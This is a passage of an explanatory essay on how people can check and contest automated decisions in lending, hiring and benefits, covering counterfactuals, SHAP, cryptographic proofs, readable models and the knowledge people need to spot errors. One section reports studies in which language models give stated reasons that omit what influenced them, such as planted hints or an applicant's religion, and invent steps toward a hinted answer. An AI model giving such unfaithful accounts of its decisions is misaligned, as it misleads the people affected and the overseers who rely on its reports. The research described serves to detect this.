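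For example, the applicant correctly learns that an income of 52,500 would have been enough. If she knows that the model is a weighted sum in which income counts in her favour, she can conclude that 60,000 would have been enough too. If she knows only that the score changes smoothly with the data, she can't rule out that it dips below the threshold again at 53,000. Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals are uninformative when the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP is uninformative when it could be a decision tree of any size. Both become informative if the applicant knows that the score can't change too sharply, or that the tree has only a few levels.

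A little technical information can make a plain reason much more useful. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues describe a 32-year-old who is told she needs another $10,000 in her account to get a loan. She plans to save $5,000 a year, and assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that saving more than she needs won't hurt her chances. She can't tell from the explanation whether either assumption is true.

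Their remedy is a card on which the bank states how far its advice holds. They made one for a model trained on German credit data, where the advice was to open a savings account and put in 100 marks. According to the card, the advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans don't affect the advice, but a new job or another dependant might. Anyone can understand the card, although the bank needs the model and some mathematics to produce it. But the bank writes the card as well as the letter, so an applicant who distrusts the letter has no better reason to trust the card.

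### What publishing the formula leaves unsettled

The applicant's calculation worked because she used the same data as the bank. Suppose the bank has recorded a debt ratio of 0.5, but the correct figure is 0.35. If she enters the correct figure with an income of 45, she gets −0.5 + 1.8 − 0.7 − 0.6 = 0, exactly enough for approval. The bank's claim now looks true, although it is false for the data the bank used. She therefore needs the bank's data on her, as well as the formula, to test the letter.

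Size is a more complicated obstacle, because an adviser with the code, the weights and the file could run even a large model, but finding out whether it is any good takes far more work. Bordt and colleagues warn that even with open code and training data, an examiner would need considerable staff and money to retrain a system built by a large team. The examiner would also struggle to argue that one reasonable design choice was wrong and another right, even though the choice can change the explanations.

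Published code also doesn't prove which code the organisation ran. The French benefits agency has released its source code, but its model has two versions. A household checking its ranking would need to know which version the agency applied, and to which data. Even then, it would have to trust that the agency used the released code to rank its file.

Cryptography can close part of this gap. The bank first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights that would no longer match if the bank changed any of them. It can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each score, which lets anyone confirm that the score came from the committed model without seeing the weights. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) gives the example of a bank proving to an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model. *ExpProof* (2025) applies the same idea to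 explanations, so a customer can confirm that the bank used the same model for everyone and followed an agreed explanation method.

Such a proof would expose a made-up figure of 45,000, but not an inaccurate one produced by an agreed method that is only approximate. Agreeing on the method in advance makes it harder for the bank to pick a convenient reason for each applicant, but the bank could still pick a convenient method at the start.

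*zkComposer* (2026) also reports that producing a proof takes substantially more computation than running the model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) cites a system that took about an hour on 128 processor cores to produce a proof for a version of GPT-2, a small, old language model. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), researchers have demonstrated such proofs for small models, but none of the four AI vendors it examined offers them. Most credit models are much smaller than GPT-2, so the computation may be less of an obstacle for a bank.

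Another option is special hardware that certifies which program it is running. *FlashProve-Next* cites measurements on one common AI chip showing that this reduced the work the chip could handle by 2.9% under heavy use and by 15.4% when it handled one request at a time. Users have to trust the chip's maker, and they need a reliable record of which model the organisation was supposed to run. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that an agency that keeps this record for its own system has a conflict of interest, and that an independent keeper is preferable.

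### Checking the reasons without the formula

The easiest way to test the bank's letter is to run her application again with an income of 45,000. If the model still refuses her, the letter is wrong. This test doesn't require anyone to publish anything. The same procedure works for mistakes in the file. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file for her. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to concern that ratio. It is much simpler for the bank to show her the record, correct it and run the application again.

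But getting a raise and applying again can't replace the rerun for her. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) explains that advice can become invalid because people follow it. When many applicants make the recommended change, the data change too, and the bank may refuse them after refitting the model. The result of her second application would therefore not prove whether the original advice was true.

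Someone who suspects that the bank has left something out needs to test several claims, and a rerun tests only one. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to try a limited set of alternative inputs, and Huang and Grote propose something similar. The person, rather than the organisation, would then choose the counterfactuals, so Kenji could ask about his race directly.

The number of questions can grow quickly, though. An employer might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but hire her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, she has to test combinations of changes too. With ten such features and just one alternative value for each, there are 1,023 combinations. Too many answers can also reveal the model or other people's data, so Huang and Grote accept a limit on the number of questions.

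If the bank carries out reruns or queries alone, the applicant has to trust that it is using the model that refused her. Applicants could try to avoid this by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied whether such a group, or an outside auditor with the same information, could detect bad explanations. In their set-up, each explanation is a simple rule that should match the model's decisions for people similar to the recipient. To check a rule, the group needs several people to whom it applies.

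With many features, such people are hard to find. Suppose a rule has 20 conditions, each on an unrelated feature and each met by half of all people. Only about one person in a million meets all 20, so even a very large group might not contain a second one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed can be extremely large, and conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations of this kind. Their proof doesn't cover SHAP. They also show that checking is feasible when the rules apply to reasonably large groups. Even a rule that passes could be misleading in some other way.

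*XAudit* (2022) offers more support for explanations as a tool for auditors. In its experiments, auditors who received explanations needed significantly fewer queries on average to test a model, but the study left incorrect explanations to future work. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. These positions are compatible because honest explanations can save an auditor time, but an auditor who doubts them still has to test the model directly.

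The remaining option is inspection by someone with deeper access, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider the only way forward. An inspector could check the 45,000 figure against the model, the file and the record of the decision while keeping the formula secret. The bank may not have everything the inspector needs. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, notes in its White Paper 116 that lenders also find it hard to tell whether an opaque credit score is wrong. To check such a score, the inspector would need access to the company that calculates it. The applicant would have to trust the inspector, but the inspector could be someone with no stake in her refusal.

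### Models that people can read

Many of these difficulties arise because a separate method produces the reasons. If the bank used a model simple enough to read, it could take the reasons directly from the model. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* gives the example of a decision tree for loan applications, in which a reader can trace each step. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in 2019. She called for an end to post-hoc methods because they can be "misleading and often wrong", according to Günther and colleagues in their work on informative explanations.

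Their own proofs support part of her argument. They conjecture that a model can have useful explanations of this kind for everyone only if it is already simple, and they prove one version of this for tabular data. But a model that is simple in their sense can still be too complicated for a person to follow. A neural network whose score can't change sharply might be an example. A bank could therefore make its explanations more informative by limiting how its model behaves, without making the model readable.

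The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Post-hoc methods work with any model, so a bank that relies on them can keep a more accurate one. If readable models make more mistakes, the bank will refuse more people who would have repaid, and those people may care more about the loan than about a clear explanation. Bordt and colleagues saw readable models as the alternative when an organisation should have no discretion, but accepted that requiring them might hold back innovation. They expected such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this in a dispute.

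In some of their experiments, a simple model did perform about as well as a complex one. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had similar overall performance and agreed on 94% of predictions. Both kinds of model also had similarly low error rates on the breast cancer data. These are small medical datasets, so the results don't show whether the same holds for credit or benefits. Even on the diabetes data, the choice of model changed the result for about one person in seventeen.

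SCHUFA's twelve criteria and the French agency's logistic regression show that readable models are practical for large organisations. The French documents contain no accuracy figures, however, so we can't tell from them whether the agency gave up any accuracy by using one. A bank that says it needs a more complex model can measure the difference by training a readable one on the same past loans and comparing the two models' errors on loans not used in training. If the readable model does as well, the bank has little reason to make applicants rely on explanations they can't check.

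## When the decision comes from a language model

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The bank gives the model each applicant's file and the lending policy, and asks for a decision and a short letter with the reasons. The letter costs almost nothing because the same model that makes the decision can write it, and it will probably read better than anything the bank's old software produced.

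With the formula, the software worked out the reasons from the numbers behind the score, however imperfectly. A language model writes text one piece at a time, and it learned to write explanations from ones people had written. Its reasons can influence the decision only if it writes them first, because everything already written affects what comes next. Even then, details in the file that the reasons never mention, such as the applicant's name, can also influence the decision. The letter might still give the true reasons, but the way the model writes it doesn't guarantee that.

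### Whether models mention what influenced them

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. In 2025, a team at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested whether this working mentions what changed the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the team took multiple-choice questions from two standard tests and added a hint that pointed to one of the options. They used six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user and an answer contained in data attached to the question. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The accounts that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more honest.

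Young tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using the same six kinds of hint and asking each model 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%, which depended more on model family and training than on size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers. The person affected by a decision would normally receive the final answer, which is less likely to mention the hint.

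More recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models still follow planted hints. The newer Claude models follow wrong hints less often than older ones, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow them fairly often and rarely mention them. All three developers show only a summary of the working for their newer models, so the results are hard to compare with the older figures. The figures also depend on who judges the working. Young cites an analysis in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Researchers who repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 found a faithfulness rate much higher than 39%.

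*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions too, not only on those with artificially planted hints. Reasoning models did better than other language models, but they were still sometimes unfaithful. Some researchers argue that a model's written reasoning can still be very useful for monitoring it, even if that reasoning is often incomplete. This is plausible for a developer looking for patterns across thousands of answers, but an applicant has only one letter and can't tell whether the reasoning in it is faithful.

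### Reasons for hiring and lending decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models that screen résumés. They changed only the details that signal a candidate's race or gender. In a simple set-up with an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the versions almost equally. When the researchers added details about a real company, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

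They then looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signal of race or gender changed. Its written reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

Asking a language model for reasons can change its decision. In one set-up, three models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9% when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they had to reason first, but it returned when the instructions also limited interviews to the top 10%. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues object that having to give reasons improves a judge's decisions but not a model's. This result partly answers them, because giving reasons can improve a language model's decisions, although not reliably.

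Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences that models leave out of their stated reasons. A language model reads sample applications and proposes details that might affect the decision. The software then writes two versions of each application, one with the detail and one without, and runs both through the model under test. The method reports a detail if it shifts decisions by a statistically significant amount and the tested model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the two versions get different decisions. The team tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions.

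Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In the refusal, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem. In the approval, it wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion in either decision. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often.

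The fictional applicant would struggle to spot the error in a reason like this, because her debt ratio is 0.5 and the bank's policy does discourage high debt. The letter would be wrong only in implying that her debt determined the decision.

Not every influence the search finds is unfair. Google's two Gemma 3 models approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, and someone might defend that preference. The search also can't find a detail that nobody proposes, and Arcuschin and colleagues warn that the altered applications may differ in more than the intended detail. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, discussed demographic details far more openly than the others, so models don't always leave them out.

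These results may not hold for the next model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models as résumé screeners. Among OpenAI's models, the gap was 2.12 points in favour of White candidates in 2023 and 0.61 points in favour of Black candidates in 2024, and the 2026 model showed no gap. An employer that changes models therefore has to test again, because the new model's written reasons may not reveal a change like this.

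### What a technical explanation would consist of

If a language model's own account of its decision is unreliable, an alternative is to examine the computation that produced the decision. As with other neural networks, the weights alone don't explain the output. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to identify the computations inside a neural network that produce its outputs.

A language model's stated reasons can differ from a technical explanation of how it reached its answer, even for simple addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. It correctly answered 95 and, when asked how, described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers found two parallel calculations inside the model. One estimated that the total was near 92, and the other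 used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ended in 5. Together these gave 95. The researchers think the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, and learned to do sums separately.

This mismatch is harmless because the school method is valid and gives the same answer. But a loan applicant may spend years acting on the reasons she receives.

To find such calculations, the researchers work through several steps:

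1. **Finding internal features.** A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network that imitates parts of the first, using 30 million internal features, only a few of which are active at a time. An internal feature is a pattern of activity that often matches one concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. It is different from an input feature such as income.
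2. **Labelling them.** The researchers read texts in which an internal feature is active and give it a name.
3. **Tracing the links.** For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones and to the output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the formula: the contribution is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of its link to the second. The researchers then remove minor links and group related features, which leaves a diagram that a person can read.
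4. **Intervening.** The diagram describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or replace internal features in the original and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

For example, Claude correctly names Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The diagram links Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. They ran a similar test on the addition features, using a journal reference in which the model has to work out the year 1995. Replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature changed the year to 1998.

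In a case closer to a real decision, the researchers described to Claude a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver results, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check. Claude chose visual disturbances. Features for the patient's condition had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication that the prompt did not name. Pregnancy contributed most to this, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude suggested checking appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. An account like this could help a loan applicant, because it shows which facts mattered most, what the model inferred from them, and how the answer changes without that inference.

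### How much current methods explain

The medical example was a textbook case, chosen because the method worked on it. Lindsey and colleagues report that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the diagrams captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The method also leaves out attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier words the model draws on. In one test, Claude was given a hard calculation and a hint about the answer, and it worked backwards from the hint to invent steps that would lead to it. The diagram showed that Claude had invented the steps, but couldn't show why it used the hint. In a loan decision, the same gap might hide why the model used a sentence about religion.

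Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that reading the diagrams takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. If each refusal took three hours, a bank with 1,000 refusals a week would need 75 full-time experts. A loan file or a résumé is also much longer than the prompts in these tests.

Automation has since reduced the work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the internal features, a slow step that people had done by hand. On questions like the one about Dallas, it found the intermediate step for 97 of 100 prompts. The team also had it annotate 1,000 diagrams and used another model to select the ones worth a person's attention. *ADAG* (2026) automates both writing the descriptions and checking them. So the hours required may soon matter less than they did in 2025.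 But readers of an automated diagram rely on plain-language labels written by a language model, which someone also has to check.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) also provides some direct evidence on whether looking inside a model helps to show what would have changed the result, which is the question applicants care about most. An AI agent was given a record of a model's behaviour and a proposed change to the prompt, and had to predict whether the change would alter the behaviour. Some agents saw only the record, while others could also use one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions. For changes that did alter the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

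This result is narrow. The three tools did not include the diagrams described above, and the agents weren't allowed to intervene on the model. The tools had also been useful in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide something. Still, they are among the better-known tools in the field, and they failed on ordinary behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the model.

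### Whether to demand it for each decision

One reading of this evidence is that unfaithful explanations make it more important to look inside the model. A bank that honestly passes on the model's reasons unchanged may still mislead the applicant, since the reasons could be false and the bank can't confirm them by reading them carefully. The invented calculation shows that evidence from inside the model can expose a false account.

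The other reading is that the methods are too immature for anyone to demand their results for every refusal. If the method worked on her file at all, the applicant would get only a partial diagram of an imitation of the model. An organisation might also use an impressive diagram to make a poor decision look well founded. Some leading researchers have lowered their ambitions. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to understand models completely to methods it can test on concrete tasks.

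The second reading is more convincing for individual decisions, mainly because there is a cheaper way to test a reason. Karvonen and colleagues obtained the correct answers for their experiment by changing the prompt and running the model again. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma 3 misstated what a short program did. After the researchers renamed two of the program's parameters, 1 of 30 contained the mistake. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about one to two dollars in computing fees.

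A bank could test the applicant's letter in the same way, but one rerun would not be enough because a language model can give different answers to the same file. The bank would have to run the original and the changed file perhaps 30 times each and compare the approval rates. If the model approves the original file in 10 of 30 runs, the applicant should know that too, because she was refused partly by chance.

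Rerunning a model can only test the changes someone thinks to make, and looking inside it might suggest others. Looking inside can also help applicants even if nothing is explained to them. Karvonen and Marks located the internal activity that distinguishes White from Black and male from female candidates in four models, and moved it to the midpoint between the groups while the models screened résumés. The gaps in interview rates fell to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. A developer can confirm from the decisions alone that the method worked.

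The balance could change if developers build models that are easier to explain. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, and the models also got better at this on new kinds of prompts. Training the models to explain their behaviour in free text gave mixed results. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes building faithfulness into training. It defines an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effect of intervening on the model, for example by masking part of the text, and if training prepared the model for such interventions. Written reasoning does not meet this definition because nothing ties the text to the model's computation.

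### Language models as translators

The bank can also avoid much of the problem by keeping its scoring model for the decision and using a language model only to write the letter. The language model receives the applicant's SHAP numbers, which show how much each feature contributed to her score, and turns them into plain text. The numbers exist before the letter, so anyone who has them can check the letter against them.

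Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens tested five language models in this role in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026). They trained scoring models on four datasets about credit, employment and education, and selected 100 people from each dataset who had received an unfavourable result. To write each letter, a language model received the person's data, typical values for accepted people, and the three features with the largest SHAP numbers. Another language model then extracted the claims from each letter, and the researchers compared them with the original numbers.

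Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly stated whether a feature had helped or hurt in 98.6% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 94.4% and the much cheaper GPT-4o mini in 71.2%. A letter contains three such reasons, so if the errors were independent, about 4% of Claude's letters and 64% of GPT-4o mini's would get at least one wrong. More capable models have appeared since, but a bank that sends many letters may prefer a cheap one.

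Most of these errors sound reasonable. In 86% of them, the letter listed something that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. In the German credit data, for instance, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. Someone who received its letter might open an account to improve her chances, which would lower her score. When all three main features were favourable, two of the models invented problems, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

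The errors also affect some groups more than others. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in the person's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men were in this range, so only 37% of women received a letter that gave the right direction for the most important feature, compared with 70% of men. Hiding the employees' gender from the language model would not fix this, because the error comes from the figure for experience.

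The two most accurate models showed no such differences in accuracy. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the race of law school applicants, 38% of its letters to non-white applicants and 12% of those to white applicants included a statement that race or gender had played no role. Letters with this statement mentioned fewer of the other features, so non-white applicants got less explanation. Withholding race largely removed the difference.

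Software can catch many mistakes about the direction of a factor's effect before a letter goes out. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts the claims from a draft, compares them with the SHAP table using a simple rule, and returns any mistakes for correction. No such table exists when a language model explains its own decision, which is a good reason to let a scoring model make the decision where it can, and have the language model write only the letter.

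Readers' approval can't replace this check. In a medical test, *NEURON* (2026) found that generated text covered about 94% of the weight in the SHAP numbers. The text scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, while the numbers alone scored 0.56. But *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites research in which people found empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones.

An accurate translation can only be as informative as the numbers behind it. One letter in the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues tells an applicant that the length of the loan counted most against the application, and that 48 months is far above the average of about 18 for approved applicants. The letter is well written and the comparison is clear, but it does not explain whether the SHAP ranking also used approved applicants as its comparison group.

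## What a person must know to judge an automated outcome

Someone can understand a decision without knowing whether it was right. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, argue that a person subject to a decision needs information to understand it, to decide whether to contest it, and to use as grounds if she does. The fictional applicant may understand that the bank refused her over her debt ratio and still not know whether she has a case.

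What else a person needs to know depends on what went wrong. Huang and Grote discuss three grounds for contesting a decision: the organisation had the wrong data, it relied on something it isn't allowed to use, or the model's general pattern doesn't hold for that person. A model can also be unsound for everyone. Huang and Grote treat that as a matter of justification, but an unsound model produces wrong decisions about individuals too, and detecting one takes different knowledge.

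### A wrong record

A wrong figure on file is the easiest kind of error to expose. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. To show the mistake, she needs to see the bank's figure and know what she owes and earns.

Seeing more of the record helps her work out why the ratio is wrong. Huang and Grote mention three possible causes: a clerical mistake, outdated data, or an incorrect formula. Suppose she pays 1,200 a month towards her debts and earns 4,000, so the ratio should be 0.3, but the bank has 0.4. If the file lists repayments of 1,600, the bank may still be counting a loan she has paid off. If it lists 1,200 and 4,000, the bank has calculated the ratio wrongly. She may have to ask what the bank counts as debt, but she doesn't need to know anything about the model.

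A letter advising Aisha to lower her ratio would have her fix finances that are already in order. According to *The Right to Explanation in AI*, Quebec's health information law lets a person ask for the reasons for a fully automated decision and the data on record, and have that data corrected.

### A reason the organisation may not use

In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for. Every application involved a personality test, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier but had received no negative feedback about his behaviour at work since then. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law on job discrimination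 (Vredenburgh 2022, *The Right to Explanation*).

Huang and Grote use the case to show how much such a complaint requires. The complaint depends on the counterfactual that Behm would have got an interview if he had done better on the test. If that is false, he did not lose the job because of the test. If it is true, he still has to show that his illness caused the low score and that it has little bearing on how well he would do the work. He can check the counterfactual by querying the model, but he needs medical evidence, his record in earlier jobs, and some knowledge of discrimination law for the rest. Another applicant with the same score and the same counterfactual might have no case if poor mental health had affected their work.

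Other reasons need less support. Kenji may need to know only that the employer would have hired him if he were white. But another employer's model may use postcodes instead of race. Postcodes are a good guide to race in highly segregated areas, but changing only an applicant's race would not change that model's decision. To spot that postcodes are standing in for race, the applicant would have to know that the model uses them and which racial groups live where.

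Behm was also lucky that a friend told him his score and that his father, a lawyer, knew what to do with it. Vredenburgh concludes that most people with the same information but no lawyer for a father would not have complained. She therefore wants organisations to give their reason for using a feature. Some employers, for example, check applicants' credit scores because they take them as a sign of trustworthiness. An applicant who learns only that she was rejected because of her credit score may assume that the employer has a good reason for using it. If she learns the reason, she can ask whether people with low scores are less trustworthy, which Vredenburgh doubts. The employer could give this reason in one sentence, and the applicant could understand it without knowing how the model works.

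### A prediction that does not fit the person

In Huang and Grote's third case, which is fictional, a hospital's model trained on lifestyle choices and basic health history predicts that a patient called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue, so the pattern makes sense in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this inherited blood disorder tend to have too much iron, so the usual link between a vegan diet and fatigue doesn't apply to him.

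To make this argument, he has to know how diet affects iron, how iron affects anaemia and fatigue, and how thalassaemia changes these effects. He also has to explain why a model that works well in general is wrong about him. Huang and Grote write that if the model is 95% accurate, he has to argue that he is probably among the 5% it gets wrong.

Some statistical knowledge would help Yaojun judge the model's prediction. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients will develop chronic fatigue, and that the model is right about 95% of those who will and 95% of those who won't. It correctly flags 475 of the 500 and wrongly flags 475 of the other 9,500. So it is 95% accurate, but half the patients it flags will never develop the condition. Before Yaojun mentions his blood disorder, the chance that the model is wrong about him is therefore 50%, not 5%. The hospital could tell him this in plain words, but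 he can't work it out from the accuracy figure alone.

His argument also has a gap that Huang and Grote don't discuss. Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so he may be at high risk for a reason unrelated to his diet. In that case he has refuted the reason given for the prediction, but the prediction could still be correct. A doctor would probably notice this, while a patient who had only read about iron might not.

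### A model that is unsound for everyone

One decision tells us very little about whether a model is reliable. Huang and Grote explain that even a good record on test cases is trustworthy only under certain conditions, for example if there are enough test cases and they resemble the cases the model will be used on. A model can do very well in testing and then fail because the population has changed.

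The fictional applicant can't check any of this from her own file, because she would need results for many other people. Even the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can directly measure only its mistakes about people it approved.

Some discrimination also shows up only when many people's outcomes are compared. Vredenburgh describes an EEOC rule of thumb under which a hiring procedure is suspect if a protected group's success rate is 80% or less of the most successful group's. If an employer hires 30 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants, the second rate is 67% of the first, and the employer has to justify its procedure. No rejected applicant could have seen this pattern alone. The pattern also doesn't establish whether a particular applicant was discriminated against. Huang and Grote point out that a model can treat groups similarly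 and still discriminate against one person, or harm a group without harming every member.

A model may also predict the wrong thing accurately. Huang and Grote give the example of using health costs to measure health needs. Test results would not reveal this problem, because the model might predict costs very well. Someone who knows the health system would see that patients who can't get treatment cost little, however ill they are.

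Some unsound methods are much easier to expose. The Australian government used an algorithm to find people who had received too much in benefits. It assumed that each person had earned their yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, the algorithm would treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those when she had no income and was entitled to benefits. Many claimants had seasonal or insecure work, so the government sent many mistaken debt notices.

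Vredenburgh reports that campaigns publicised the general method, and that people could then correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own debt. The sentence "we assume you earned the same amount every fortnight" is a technical explanation, because it describes the calculation the government applied to everyone. A claimant needs only her payslips and some arithmetic to see what is wrong with it.

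### Five kinds of knowledge

These cases require knowledge of one's own circumstances, the domain (such as medicine, lending or the job in question), statistics, law and machine learning. The table shows what each kind of knowledge contributes to recognising each error.

| What is wrong | Own circumstances | Domain | Statistics | Law | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record (Aisha) | Essential: her real debts and income | A little: what counts as debt | Not needed | A little: how to get the record corrected | Not needed |
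| Forbidden reason (Behm) | Essential: his diagnosis and work history | Essential: what the job requires | Useful for finding a pattern across applicants | Essential: which reasons the employer may not use | Useful if other features stand in for the forbidden one |
| Poor fit (Yaojun) | Essential: his blood disorder | Essential: how iron, diet and fatigue are related | Essential: how often such predictions are wrong | A little: how to get a review | Useful for finding out whether the model considered the disorder |
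| Unsound model | Useful as a first warning | Essential: whether the model predicts the right thing | Essential: error rates for many people | Useful: what standard the model must meet | Essential for checking how developers trained and tested it |

The table's entries describe typical cases. The Australian method, for example, belongs in the last row, but claimants could see its flaw without knowing statistics or machine learning. Even where the table gives legal knowledge a small part, people still have to know that they can complain. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists ignorance of legal rights, along with cost and time, among the barriers to appealing in court.

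A person needs to understand machine learning only to judge whether a model is sound for everyone, and specialists are best placed to do that. Checking for the other three errors requires knowing the decision subject's circumstances, which she usually knows better than anyone else.

### Evidence for a review and evidence for a reversal

How much a person must know also depends on whether she is asking for a review or a reversal. For a review, Huang and Grote require evidence of a serious possibility of error and leave the exact level of proof to the law or the practice of the field.

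A wrong record justifies a review, but correcting it may not change the result. Suppose the fictional applicant discovers that the bank recorded her debt ratio as 0.5 when it was 0.35. With her income of 30,000 and her recent move, the corrected score is −0.5 + 1.2 − 0.7 − 0.6 = −0.6, so the bank would still refuse her. She could learn this from the formula or from a rerun with the correct ratio.

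The counterfactual, the diagnosis and a good work record should be enough to get Behm a review. The employer might then reply that the test predicts who does well in the job, and answering that would take evidence about the test and the work. Yaojun's diagnosis should also lead to a review, but it can't overturn the prediction as long as thalassaemia itself might put him at risk. A doctor's examination would help more than more information about the model.

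Proof that a model is unsound doesn't show that a particular decision was wrong, because an unsound model is still right about some people. A person judged by a model shown to be unsound has a good claim to a new decision by a better method, though the outcome may be the same.

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) suggests numerical triggers for appeals. A rejected applicant would have grounds for appeal if changing something that should not matter reversed the result or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points. In one example, Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant, scores 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She would have scored 0.71 if her graduation year were 2011 instead of 1991. The employer would then have to justify the difference, perhaps by arguing that the job needs recent training, but would not automatically have to reverse the rejection. Stewart presents the thresholds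 as adjustable.

A low threshold for triggering a review reduces what the person has to know. Maria doesn't need to prove discrimination or understand why the score rose, because the reviewer has better access and more expertise to investigate both. However, organisations would carry out more reviews that change nothing.

### When the inside of the model matters

If Aisha's bank has an outdated loan on file, she won't find the mistake by studying the bank's formula. Knowing how the model works also adds little to a test of its reliability, because that test is based on the model's track record. Huang and Grote cite the view that, for this purpose, it makes no difference whether anyone can see how the model works.

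That view is too strong if the test cases share a flaw with the training cases. A model may have learned to rely on something that only happened to accompany the outcome in the training data. If the same coincidence appears in the test cases, the error rates will look excellent, and examining what the model relies on may be the only way to discover the problem before the model fails in use. Huang and Grote note that some researchers consider explanations a mere sanity check here, and prefer to prepare the data better or to detect cases unlike those in training.

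When the mistake is in the calculation itself, as with the Australian debts, a person must know the calculation to find it. The same would be true for Aisha if the bank had the right figures for her debts and income but combined them wrongly, though she would need only the formula for the ratio, not the rest of the model.

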